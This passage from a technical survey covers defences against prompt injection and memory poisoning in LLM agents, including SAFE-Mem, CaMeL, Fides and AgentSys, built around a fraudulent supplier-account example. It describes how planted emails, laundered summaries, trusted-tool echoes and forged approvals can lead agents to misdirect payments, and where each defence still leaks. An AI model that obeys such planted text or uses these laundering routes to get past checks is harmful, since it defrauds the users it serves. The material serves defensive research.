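| Store nothing after the agent reads the inbox | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Limit each item to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | not applicable |
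| Block sending after exposure to untrusted text | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

The averages don't show that some defences made the assistant fail every task of a certain kind. When the assistant stored nothing after reading the inbox, it failed every task that depended on remembering something from those sessions. Storing only the user's messages made it forget its own earlier answers. When memory worked by searching old conversations, this cut success on tasks that needed those answers from 95% to 25%. The last defence stopped every attack by design, but the assistant could no longer read an email and reply to it in the same session.

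Either of the first two restrictions on storage would probably have kept the false account number out of the printing firm's memory. The 80-character limit would not have stopped it, because an account number is shorter than that.

With memory switched off, the attack succeeded in 5% of cases, but average task success was only 18%. Hu and colleagues found a similar loss in their coding test, where agents scored between 1.4 and 2.6 out of 100 without memory and between 57 and 77 when they could retrieve the user's preferences. These tests are designed to require memory, so they overstate the loss for tasks that don't need it. The printing firm could switch memory off only for payments and take account numbers from its supplier register.

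### The cost of dropping whole records

The SAFE-Mem paper cites Cerruti and colleagues for the finding that withholding whole records can reduce authorised use by up to 40 points. The figure matches a result from their test of source filtering, which deletes a permission record unless every source the record cites has the authority to grant permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, while legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, a drop of 39.9 points.

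That loss is an average, so "up to 40" understates the worst case. In procurement, legitimate actions fell from 96.2% to 12.8%, and in finance from 98.8% to 28.0%. In cybersecurity nothing changed, because no record cited a source the filter would reject.

The losses were large because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague's message. At the printing firm, it would delete a record of the owner's approval if the record also cited an email from the bookkeeper. The filter also missed some errors, because a record can cite the right person and still describe a permission that has since ended. Cerruti and colleagues also tried having the model extract only changes, which ordinary software then applied to the records. This cut unauthorised actions to 9.3%, but legitimate ones fell to 68.6%, mostly because the model missed changes.

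### How SAFE-Mem labels a claim

SAFE-Mem keeps claims from outside sources but limits what the agent can use them for. It breaks stored text into single-statement claims and gives each one three labels.

**Kind**, written $\kappa(c)$, is what the claim would affect if the agent accepted it. The kinds run from weakest to strongest:

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Reports what a source said | The email says the account has changed |
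| Attribute | States a fact about someone or something | The supplier's account ends in 41 |
| Preference | Guides choices for a person | The owner prefers recycled paper |
| Rule | Applies whenever a condition holds | Phone the supplier before changing an account |
| Permission | Changes what the agent may do or whom it trusts | The assistant may pay invoices under £500 |

**Authority**, $\alpha(c)$, is the strongest kind of claim that the source of claim $c$ can establish. Software sets it based on the channel the text came through. The user's own messages can establish a permission, another person in the conversation can establish at most an attribute, and emails, web pages and tool results can establish only a description.

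**Scope**, $s(c)$, is the set of people over whom that authority holds. One user's messages have no authority over another user.

The claim's effective level is the lower of its kind and its authority:

$$\lambda(c)=\min(\kappa(c),\alpha(c))$$

An email that says "you may pay this account without checking" is worded as a permission, but it has only the authority of a description. Rewriting it does not raise that authority, because a claim takes the lowest authority of anything the model was reading when it extracted the claim. The same rule applies when the agent saves its own answers to memory. A claim's authority can rise only if the user explicitly asks the agent to remember something, and only to the level of the kind of claim the user asked it to keep.

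When a request $q$ arrives, a model decides what kind of claim it needs, $u(q)$, and whom it concerns, $t(q)$. An entry $x$ can enter the context only if:

$$\lambda(x)\ge u(q)\;\land\;\bigl(u(q)=\text{description}\;\lor\;t(q)\in s(x)\bigr)$$

The memory entry must be strong enough for the intended use. Its authority must also cover the person concerned, unless the request only asks what a source said.

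SAFE-Mem applies this rule before it ranks entries by similarity, so copies of the fraudster's claim cannot crowd the firm's own record out of the results. This also makes security depend less on how many entries are returned. When Li and colleagues varied that number, attack success on GPT-4o-mini stayed between 6.2% and 7.1%.

### The supplier's email under SAFE-Mem

Suppose the owner told the assistant in January to remember that the supplier's account ends in 41. This memory is an attribute with the owner's authority. The March email says that the account now ends in 77. The model may label this claim as an attribute too, but the email can establish only a description, so the claim's effective level is description.

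If the owner asks what the supplier's email said, the request needs only a description, so the assistant can report that the email announced a new account. If the owner asks it to pay the latest invoice, the request needs at least an attribute. The January record can then enter the context but the March claim cannot, so the assistant has no basis in memory for treating the new account number as the firm's decision.

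SAFE-Mem also checks tool calls. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to look up what the email said and then pay the supplier. If the model classifies this as a request for a description, the false account number enters the context. The software still refuses the transfer if the account number is missing from the owner's request and appears only in memory entries below the attribute level. This check covers only numbers from memory, so it would not stop the assistant from copying a false number from a forged invoice it had just opened.

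If the supplier really has changed its account, the assistant can use the new number once the owner asks it to remember the details in the email. But if the fraudster has fooled the owner, the same request gives the false number the owner's authority. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Test results

Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, which supplied the attacks and harmless requests to remember things, and on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. An attack counts as successful if an answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. Recall is the share of requests to remember something for which the agent later gave the right content. Accuracy is measured on LoCoMo, which contains no attacks.

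The four content-based defences examine the text itself. A-MemGuard checks whether retrieved memories agree, DRIFT isolates planted instructions, RandEC uses a classifier, and the sanitizer uses a language model to clean the text.

| Measure and model | No defence | A-MemGuard | DRIFT | RandEC | Sanitizer | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 13.1% | 25.1% | 21.8% | 24.2% | 2.6% |
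| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 41.0% | 40.4% | 27.3% | 48.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 7.1% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 18.7% | 26.5% | 28.5% | 32.8% | 1.9% |
| **Recall** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 75.9% | 70.3% | 75.9% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.5% | 73.5% | 81.5% | 72.3% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.5% | 56.2% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 84.3% |
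| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 64.7% | 71.9% | 73.1% | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| **Accuracy** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 50.2% | 38.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.5% | 38.9% | 39.5% | 38.6% | 39.5% | 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50.4% | 19.7% | 50.4% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.2% | 20.1% | 44.0% | 41.6% | 44.1% | 47.0% |

Under SAFE-Mem with GPT-4o-mini, the planted memory was in storage in 57.6% of attack cases but reached the context in only 2.8%, compared with 55.7% without a defence. TMA-NM, a stricter system that refuses anything derived from outside content, had a similar attack success rate, but its recall was below 10%.

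The gain in accuracy comes from SAFE-Mem's better memory system, which also returns passages in people's original words. The filter itself lowers accuracy by just under four points. With the same memory and no filter, accuracy was 64.9% on GPT-5.6-terra and 58.4% on GPT-4o-mini. The better memory was also more dangerous without the filter, and attack success reached 62.3% on GPT-4o-mini.

On LongMemEval, another test of memory, overall accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.2% to 58.2%, but accuracy fell on some kinds of question. It dropped from 33.3% to 16.7% on the 30 questions about preferences, and from 39.1% to 33.1% on questions that combined several sessions.

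In the health-record test, SAFE-Mem removed only 2.0% of the memories useful for harmless questions, far fewer than separate stores did. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient for 72.4% of the victim's questions. The tool check blocked this code each time, so the patient data stayed safe, but the user did not get a correct answer.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the attacks to target particular parts of SAFE-Mem, for example by making an email look as if the user had signed it. The rewrites raised attack success by at most 1.4 points. They used fixed templates, which is a weaker test than the repeated search Piet and colleagues used.

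### When the classifier or extractor errs

The agent's own language model decides what a request needs. It reads only the request when making this decision, so text in a stored email cannot influence it. GPT-5.6-terra chose the same kind as the human labels for 84.7% of requests, and GPT-4o-mini did so for 68.7%. Both did better at separating descriptions from all stronger kinds, with 94.0% and 85.3% agreement.

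That distinction matters most for security. If the model wrongly decides that a request needs only a description, claims from outside emails can enter the context. Their label limits them to description, but this works only if the answering model follows it. When Li and colleagues relied on such labels for all the entries they would normally withhold, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini. The opposite mistake makes the agent less useful by withholding a report that would have answered the question. A mistake about whom the request concerns can also block the owner's records.

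The extractor, which turns text into claims, can do less damage when it mislabels an email, because the email's low authority keeps the effective level at description even if the extractor calls the fraudster's claim a permission. But if it labels the owner's rule as a description, the assistant can no longer follow that rule. Mistaking a passing remark about an email for a request to remember it is more dangerous, because this can give the email's claims the owner's authority. The model's judgement of such requests matched human labels for 84% of sentences.

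The software must also record the channel correctly. If the owner pastes the supplier's email into the chat and the software treats the whole message as the owner's words, every claim in the email gets the owner's authority. SAFE-Mem assumes that these records are accurate.

In longer tasks, an agent may search its memory several times using queries it writes itself. A poisoned web page could influence one of those queries and make it look like a request for a description. Li and colleagues suggest deriving the purpose of each search from the user's original request, but leave this to future work.

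## Keeping web pages, emails and tool results away from the planning model

A payment task requires reading the supplier's invoice, so least exposure cannot remove it. In several designs, one model plans without reading text from outsiders, and a second model reads that text but has little or no power to act on it.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) describes an early version of this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes values between the two models.

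Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email from the controller, which fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the controller passes the real text to the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. It has planned the whole task without reading the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary but cannot make the privileged model call a tool.

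Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and show it to the privileged model. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. It also does not protect a user who pastes hostile text into the request.

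*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of six patterns. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Each pattern gives up some flexibility, because the researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models.

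| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
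| Dual model | The privileged model handles names that stand for hidden values | Corrupt the value behind a name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and software runs it on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

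In one published example of map-reduce, an agent looks for this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything, instructions in a hostile file can make it send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but the attacker could achieve the same thing by writing a fake invoice.

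In this catalogue, context minimisation protects against malicious text in the user's message, not in tool results, which is a narrower meaning than in some other writing about agents. In the catalogue's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to force a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query, removes the customer's message from the context, and only then lets the model write a reply from the query's results.

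### CaMeL's labelled variables

An attacker may still be able to change a value that is hidden from the privileged model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper, pointed out this flaw in Willison's pattern, as he describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, but if an attacker has planted text in them, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never sees the address, then tells the controller to send the document there.

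The DeepMind researchers' system, CaMeL, therefore keeps track of where each value came from. For a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
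3. The quarantined model extracts the address, which must have the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is as untrusted as the email was.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the recipient is a known, trusted address, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

Each value carries two labels, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls Readers (who may see the value) and Sources (where it came from). CaMeLoT is an extension that checks the program before it runs and treats a value as untrusted unless it can establish that the value is safe.

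CaMeL fixes its plan before any untrusted text arrives and checks the data that the plan uses against policies. But somebody has to write and maintain those policies. The DeepMind researchers also acknowledge that frequent requests for approval can tire users, who may then approve everything.

### Fides and the supplier payment

Fides, a system from Microsoft, also hides untrusted values behind variables, but its planning model chooses each step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (who may read it). If the software derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label $\ell$ of $z$ combines theirs:

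$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both of the labels it combines, so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

When a tool returns a result, Fides compares the label of each field with the label of the planning model's context. It replaces a field with a variable name only if showing the field would make the context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can query a quarantined model about a hidden value. It can also read the value directly, but its context then takes on the value's label, and the policies may then block consequential actions.

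Here is an illustrative trace of the supplier payment in this style. Only the bookkeeper can edit the supplier register, so its contents are trusted.

| Step | What the planning model calls | What it sees afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_invoice(supplier)` | `#invoice_1` | Untrusted |
| 2 | `query_llm("amount due", #invoice_1, number)` | `#amount_1` | Untrusted |
| 3 | `look_up_account(supplier)` | The account ending in 41 | Trusted |
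| 4 | `pay(account ending in 41, #amount_1)` | `#receipt_1` | Untrusted, because the amount was |

The software fills in the amount when it runs step 4. An instruction hidden in the invoice has no effect on which tools the planning model calls, because the model never reads the invoice.

The planning model could have skipped the register and taken the account number from the invoice as a second hidden value. Whether the payment then goes through depends on the policy. Costa and colleagues discuss a simple policy under which a call is safe if the model chose it based on trusted inputs. That policy would allow the transfer to a fraudster's account, because the false number did not influence the choice to pay. A stricter policy also requires trusted arguments. The firm would want to require this for the account but not for the amount, since every amount comes from an invoice that an outsider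 wrote.

### A short-lived worker for each tool call

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, start from the fact that planted text stays in an ordinary agent's context after it arrives. On AgentDojo, in tasks that took an unprotected agent four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text came with the first result and 15.4% when it came with the second. AgentSys keeps raw results out of the main model's context altogether:

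1. The main model chooses a tool and declares which fields it wants back, such as an amount and a due date. It does this before it sees any result.
2. The software runs the tool and gives the raw result to a new worker model. The worker also receives the list of fields and a short record of earlier calls, but not the user's request or the conversation.
3. The worker fills in the fields. It can call more tools to do this, and each of those calls gets a worker of its own.
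4. The software passes the completed fields to the main model and discards the worker's context.

A worker that has read hostile text can still call tools, unlike Willison's quarantined model. To limit the danger, a validator model checks any worker call that could have side effects, such as sending an email. The validator sees the user's request and the record of calls, but no raw results. If it refuses a call, a sanitizer model strips the raw result of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. The software limits the number of retries.

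Wen and colleagues tested the parts separately on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |
| Without isolated workers | 62.49% | 50.19% | 8.62% |
| Without the validator (every result sanitized) | 50.85% | 53.16% | 0.18% |
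| Without the sanitizer | 57.66% | 52.53% | 1.54% |
| Isolated workers only | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 33.39% | 0.00% |

Isolation alone cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%, while the validator and sanitizer without isolation left it at 8.62%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the full system's attack success rate was 4.25%.

The effect on ordinary tasks is less clear. Wen and colleagues attribute the full AgentSys system's gain of less than one point over the undefended agent to a shorter, cleaner context, but isolation alone reduced task completion by about seven points. AgentSys also used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent (3.25 million against 0.82 million), though CaMeL used 6.09 million.

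### What still gets through

A declared field can carry a false account number, just as a typed memory record can. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a set of computer-checked proofs about agents, models this weakness in the dual-model pattern. An injection there can only corrupt an answer, but the attacker may choose any answer. That answer may depend on everything the question passes to the quarantined model, including secrets, so a question about one invoice should not include the firm's whole correspondence.

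Restricting the type of an answer limits how much an attacker can convey. Fides ranks answers by how much information they can hold, from yes-or-no answers through fixed lists to free text. In one of its examples, the quarantined model answers only whether an email asks for a meeting, and the planning model uses that answer to decide whether to create a calendar event. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes or no unlikely to carry a prompt injection. But small values can still do harm. An eight-digit account number holds about 27 bits, too little for a written instruction but enough to redirect a payment.

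An attacker's instructions can still reach the main model if workers return free text. In AgentSys, the main model reads the values that workers return, so an attacker can put an instruction in a field meant for a supplier's name. AgentSys also doesn't enforce the declared fields. The software rejects an answer only if it is not valid JSON, a common format for structured data, and Wen and colleagues describe the fields as a "best-effort" guide for the worker. The validator may also read text influenced by an attacker, because its record includes the arguments of earlier calls, and a worker that has read hostile text may have written some of them.

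Wen and colleagues tried to exploit the return channel with text that told workers to add an extra field. This raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. When another model repeatedly rewrote the attack using feedback from failed attempts, the rate reached 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. These rates are low, but banking tasks are the closest to the supplier payment.

A fixed plan can also include choices that are made while it runs. The program that CaMeL writes may contain branches, such as paying an invoice today if it is overdue and scheduling the payment otherwise. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, points out that untrusted data can determine which branch the program takes, although it cannot add a new one. A fraudster could bring a payment forward by changing the invoice's due date.

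When an agent uses web pages, even a program without branches may depend on untrusted content. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on a CaMeL-style agent whose task was to upvote a particular forum post. The program specified which button to click, but a second model had to find it on the page. The attacker posted a false notice about the voting buttons, aiming to make the agent downvote a different post without changing the program.

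### Unfinished tasks

The planning model cannot fully plan some tasks in advance. If the owner asks the assistant to do everything on today's to-do list, the planning model has to learn what is on the list before it can choose its tools. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent, and counted them in each part of AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks that are data dependent in each part, alongside the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

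| Area | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | Fides with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against Fides or the ordinary agent. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against Fides, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark misjudged. In these tests, the policies were enough to stop the attacks, and hiding values mainly let the agent finish more tasks under them. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels suited the benchmark unusually well. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

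Fides's completion rate on banking tasks was 46 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary agent without checks. Many of the failures were intended, because those tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions. Others came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables, which also explains much of the loss on travel tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's difficulty with writing programs may also explain part of CaMeL's low score in the AgentSys tests.

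Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from such defences at up to 30% across AgentDojo, but they object to the usual comparison. It requires the protected agent to finish without help, while the unprotected agent can take any action as if a person had approved it. Real products often ask the user before they do something consequential. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many approvals each task needs. Let $n$ be the number of tasks and $v_i$ the number of calls in task $i$ that fail the policy check and need a person's approval. The share of tasks completed with at most $k$ approvals each is:

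$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \text{the agent completes task } i \text{ and } v_i \le k\,\}\bigr|$$

The protected agents do better on this measure. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals allowed, an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks. Adding labels and policy checks raised that to 35.5%, and Fides completed 50.1%.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planning model is given the labels and the policies. It reached 59.1%. Before opening a hidden value, the planning model must give a reason and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document, so one endorsement of an email containing ten tasks can replace ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals across the benchmark, while Fides completed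 75.7% with about 37.

Endorsement also increases what an attacker can influence by deceiving the owner. If the owner endorses a forged invoice, the planning model can read everything in it as trusted text. The tests were based on the assumption that people would approve the harmless actions and stop the hostile ones, so they do not measure how often users would endorse the wrong document.

When a task does not depend on untrusted content, the separation seems to have very little downside. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment on or upvote posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted the ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as that agent in every comparison, because planted instructions did not divert it.

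### One shared context in popular agents

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of separation in agents that people use. They compare an agent to an operating system. The language model is like an untrusted user, and the software around it is like the kernel, the core that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed requests that a program can make to the kernel, and the context to a program's working memory.

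An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so programs that a script runs in a row can't read each other's and exchange results only through explicit channels such as files. Without isolation, an agent's tools all share one context.

Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Each was the most popular project of its type on GitHub. None deliberately isolated one task from another. Summarising a long context could separate tasks to some extent by accident, but a summary can retain planted text.

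Several of the agents had other protections. NemoClaw, for example, runs the whole agent in a sandbox. This limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, but it does not keep an email's text away from the model that is about to make a permitted payment. The study left out coding agents such as Claude Code. Pirch and colleagues consider isolation feasible and suggest giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, much as AgentSys does.

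### Saving results for a later session

All of these designs separate trusted from untrusted text during a task, but they mostly treat stored memory as clean or leave it out. According to Kolluri and colleagues, Prudentia, Fides and CaMeL all assume that the attacker controls some outside data sources and that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Dongol's proofs treat data kept from an earlier session as a secret to protect, not as something an attacker may have written. AgentSys describes its method as memory management, but the memory it manages is the context of the current task.

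Suppose the printing firm's assistant uses one of these designs when the March email arrives. The software hides the email behind a variable, and the quarantined model extracts the new account number. The planning model never reads the email or the number. At the end of the session, the software saves a note that the supplier's account ends in 77, but without the label.

Six weeks later, the owner asks for the payment and the software retrieves the note. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes agents whose planner reads retrieved memories together with the user's request. In such an agent, the false number is now in a context that the software treats as trusted, so a policy that requires a trusted account number would allow the payment.

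Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* that CaMeL and similar defences were not designed to preserve a source's level of trust when a model rewrites text for storage. Ouyang and Hou (2026) make the same point about Fides in *MemLineage*. Fides's formal model does label whatever a tool writes to its data store, so it could in principle cover memory too, but the software would have to keep the labels between sessions and reapply them when it retrieves an entry.

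Labels have to be fairly precise to be useful. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design modelled on operating systems, labels each memory entry separately, because one combined label for a whole session would mark most of its memory as untrusted and secret, making it unusable. With separate labels, the software could hide the supplier's new account number again in April and still show the planning model the owner's notes.

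## Why permission cannot be read off the context

Once the supplier's new account number has lost its label, only the surrounding text can indicate whether anyone approved the change. The model, or a second model that checks it, could use that text to judge whether the payment is allowed. But someone can forge an approval in the text, and a careful forgery reads like a genuine record. Programmers encountered a version of this problem long before language models, in a program that had more permissions than the people using it.

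### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the "nearly true story" of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the file for debugging output. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the billing records.

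Checking the file name would not have solved this. If the compiler refused to write to any file in its own directory, it would also block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission from the engineers. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using for a given write, so the operating system accepted the user's file name because the compiler itself had permission to write to that file. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would supply a capability for the debugging file, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply one for it.

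An agent with access to a bank account or a company database is in the same position as the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes permissions as a set $R$ of pairs, where $(a, b)$ means that $a$ may access $b$. A confused deputy attack exploits a case where $(\text{agent}, \text{resource})$ is in $R$ but $(\text{user}, \text{resource})$ is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up using its own access.

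A stored note can lead to the same failure. In another of their examples, an agent reads a malicious document and stores a note that a user, Alice, has temporary administrator rights over all databases. When Alice later requests data, the agent retrieves the note and behaves as if $(\text{Alice}, \text{database})$ were in $R$, although the note has not changed $R$. If the database checks Alice's account, it refuses the request whatever the agent has read. If it checks only the agent's account, the outcome depends on whether the agent accepts the note as true.

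The wording of a request also cannot establish whether it is permitted. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which is routine cleanup when an authorised user sends it and sabotage when an attacker sends the same words. Permission depends on who sent the instruction, what the task is and what the sender may access.

### Three ways to launder untrusted text

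The agent might do better if it considered where the note about Alice came from, but the visible signs of a text's origin can change as the text passes through an agent. Such a change is called laundering when it makes untrusted text look as if it came from a trusted source. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three routes for laundering.

| Route | How it hides the source | At the printing firm |
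|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | The agent rewrites the text, which then reads like one of its own notes | The assistant notes that the supplier now uses the account ending in 77 |
| A trusted tool that repeats attacker text | The text comes back as the output of a tool the software trusts | The accounts program returns a comment that someone copied from the email |
| Several planted items | The items seem to confirm one another | Three emails from different addresses give the same number |

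Many defences decide how far to trust an entry from its content or from links to whatever it came from. Louck calls such a defence malleable if an attacker can transform an entry so that it gains authority without genuine approval from the user or a trusted source. Formally, a defence $D$ gives each memory entry $x$ one of three levels, which in rising order are untrusted, agent and trusted. The defence is malleable if, for some entry $x$ and some sequence of laundering steps $\tau$:

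$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$$

A filter that rates the supplier's email as untrusted, but rates the assistant's paraphrase of it as the agent's own note, is malleable.

Louck's first theorem states that any gate that decides from content, or from a link to the source that itself depends on content, is malleable. Such a gate can allow a consequential action based on untrusted text without the user's approval or enough independent confirmation. Louck established this with a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a simplified system. The system had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two independent confirmations. The checker found a three-step failure in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase.

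A small model can show that a failure exists, but the checker tested only the decision rules that Louck wrote into it. The theorem is also too broad if read literally, because a gate that refuses everything cannot fail in this way. It is better read as a claim about gates that let harmless-looking entries lead to actions. The theorem also does not cover records of descent like those that Ameur and colleagues keep, because paraphrasing cannot remove them.

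Louck then tested how well judging content works in practice. A language model scored memory entries from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the gate blocked an action. The test covered three models, with 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
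| 20 | 85% | 19% |
| 50 | 89% | 22% |
| 75 | All | 26% |
| 100 | All | 56% |

The judge stopped every attack only at a threshold of 0, where the gate also blocked every legitimate action. At 75, the lowest tested threshold that allowed all the legitimate actions, about a quarter of the attacks got through. These results are rough because the test was small, and a better judge might improve them. But filters that check entries before storage had the same difficulty with attacks that looked like ordinary facts.

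Defences that follow links to the source have a different weakness. Louck compared two versions of such a defence. The lenient version allowed an action when the links were inconclusive, and it let through 78% of the attacks that used a summary and 74% of those that used a trusted tool. The strict version refused whenever the links were inconclusive. It stopped all the summary attacks but still let through 74% of the trusted-tool attacks, because the text really had come from that tool. It also blocked every legitimate action with inconclusive links. Louck built both versions for the test, so the figures describe the approach rather than a particular product. Louck's own design, TMA-NM, instead ties an entry's authority to the channel through which its content first arrived.

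### A limit on judging by text alone

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on authorizers, the components that decide whether a proposed action may run. A more capable authorizer would presumably catch more forgeries, but the limit applies however capable it is. They call an authorizer text-only if nothing in its input except the text itself shows who wrote which part.

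Suppose the input includes a record that gives an account number, such as a notice of new bank details. Let $P_L$ be the probability distribution of the whole input when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $P_A$ the distribution when an attacker did. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the probabilities that the authorizer allows a payment to the account in each case. Then:

$$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

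TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. When the possible texts form a list, it is half the sum of the differences in their probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(P_L, P_A) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \lvert P_L(t) - P_A(t)\rvert$$

The proof rests on the fact that the authorizer must treat the same text in the same way whoever wrote it. Let $g(t)$ be the probability that it allows the payment after reading text $t$. Both $p_L$ and $p_A$ are averages of this one function, with different weights, so:

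$$p_L - p_A = \sum_t g(t)\,\bigl(P_L(t) - P_A(t)\bigr)$$

Since $g(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the authorizer allows exactly those texts that a legitimate source is more likely to write. This maximum equals the total variation distance, so no authorizer can exceed it. An authorizer could reach it only if its designer knew both distributions.

Suppose that genuine and forged notices of new bank details come in three kinds, and that the rest of the input is the same in every case.

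| Kind of notice | Share of genuine notices | Share of forged notices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
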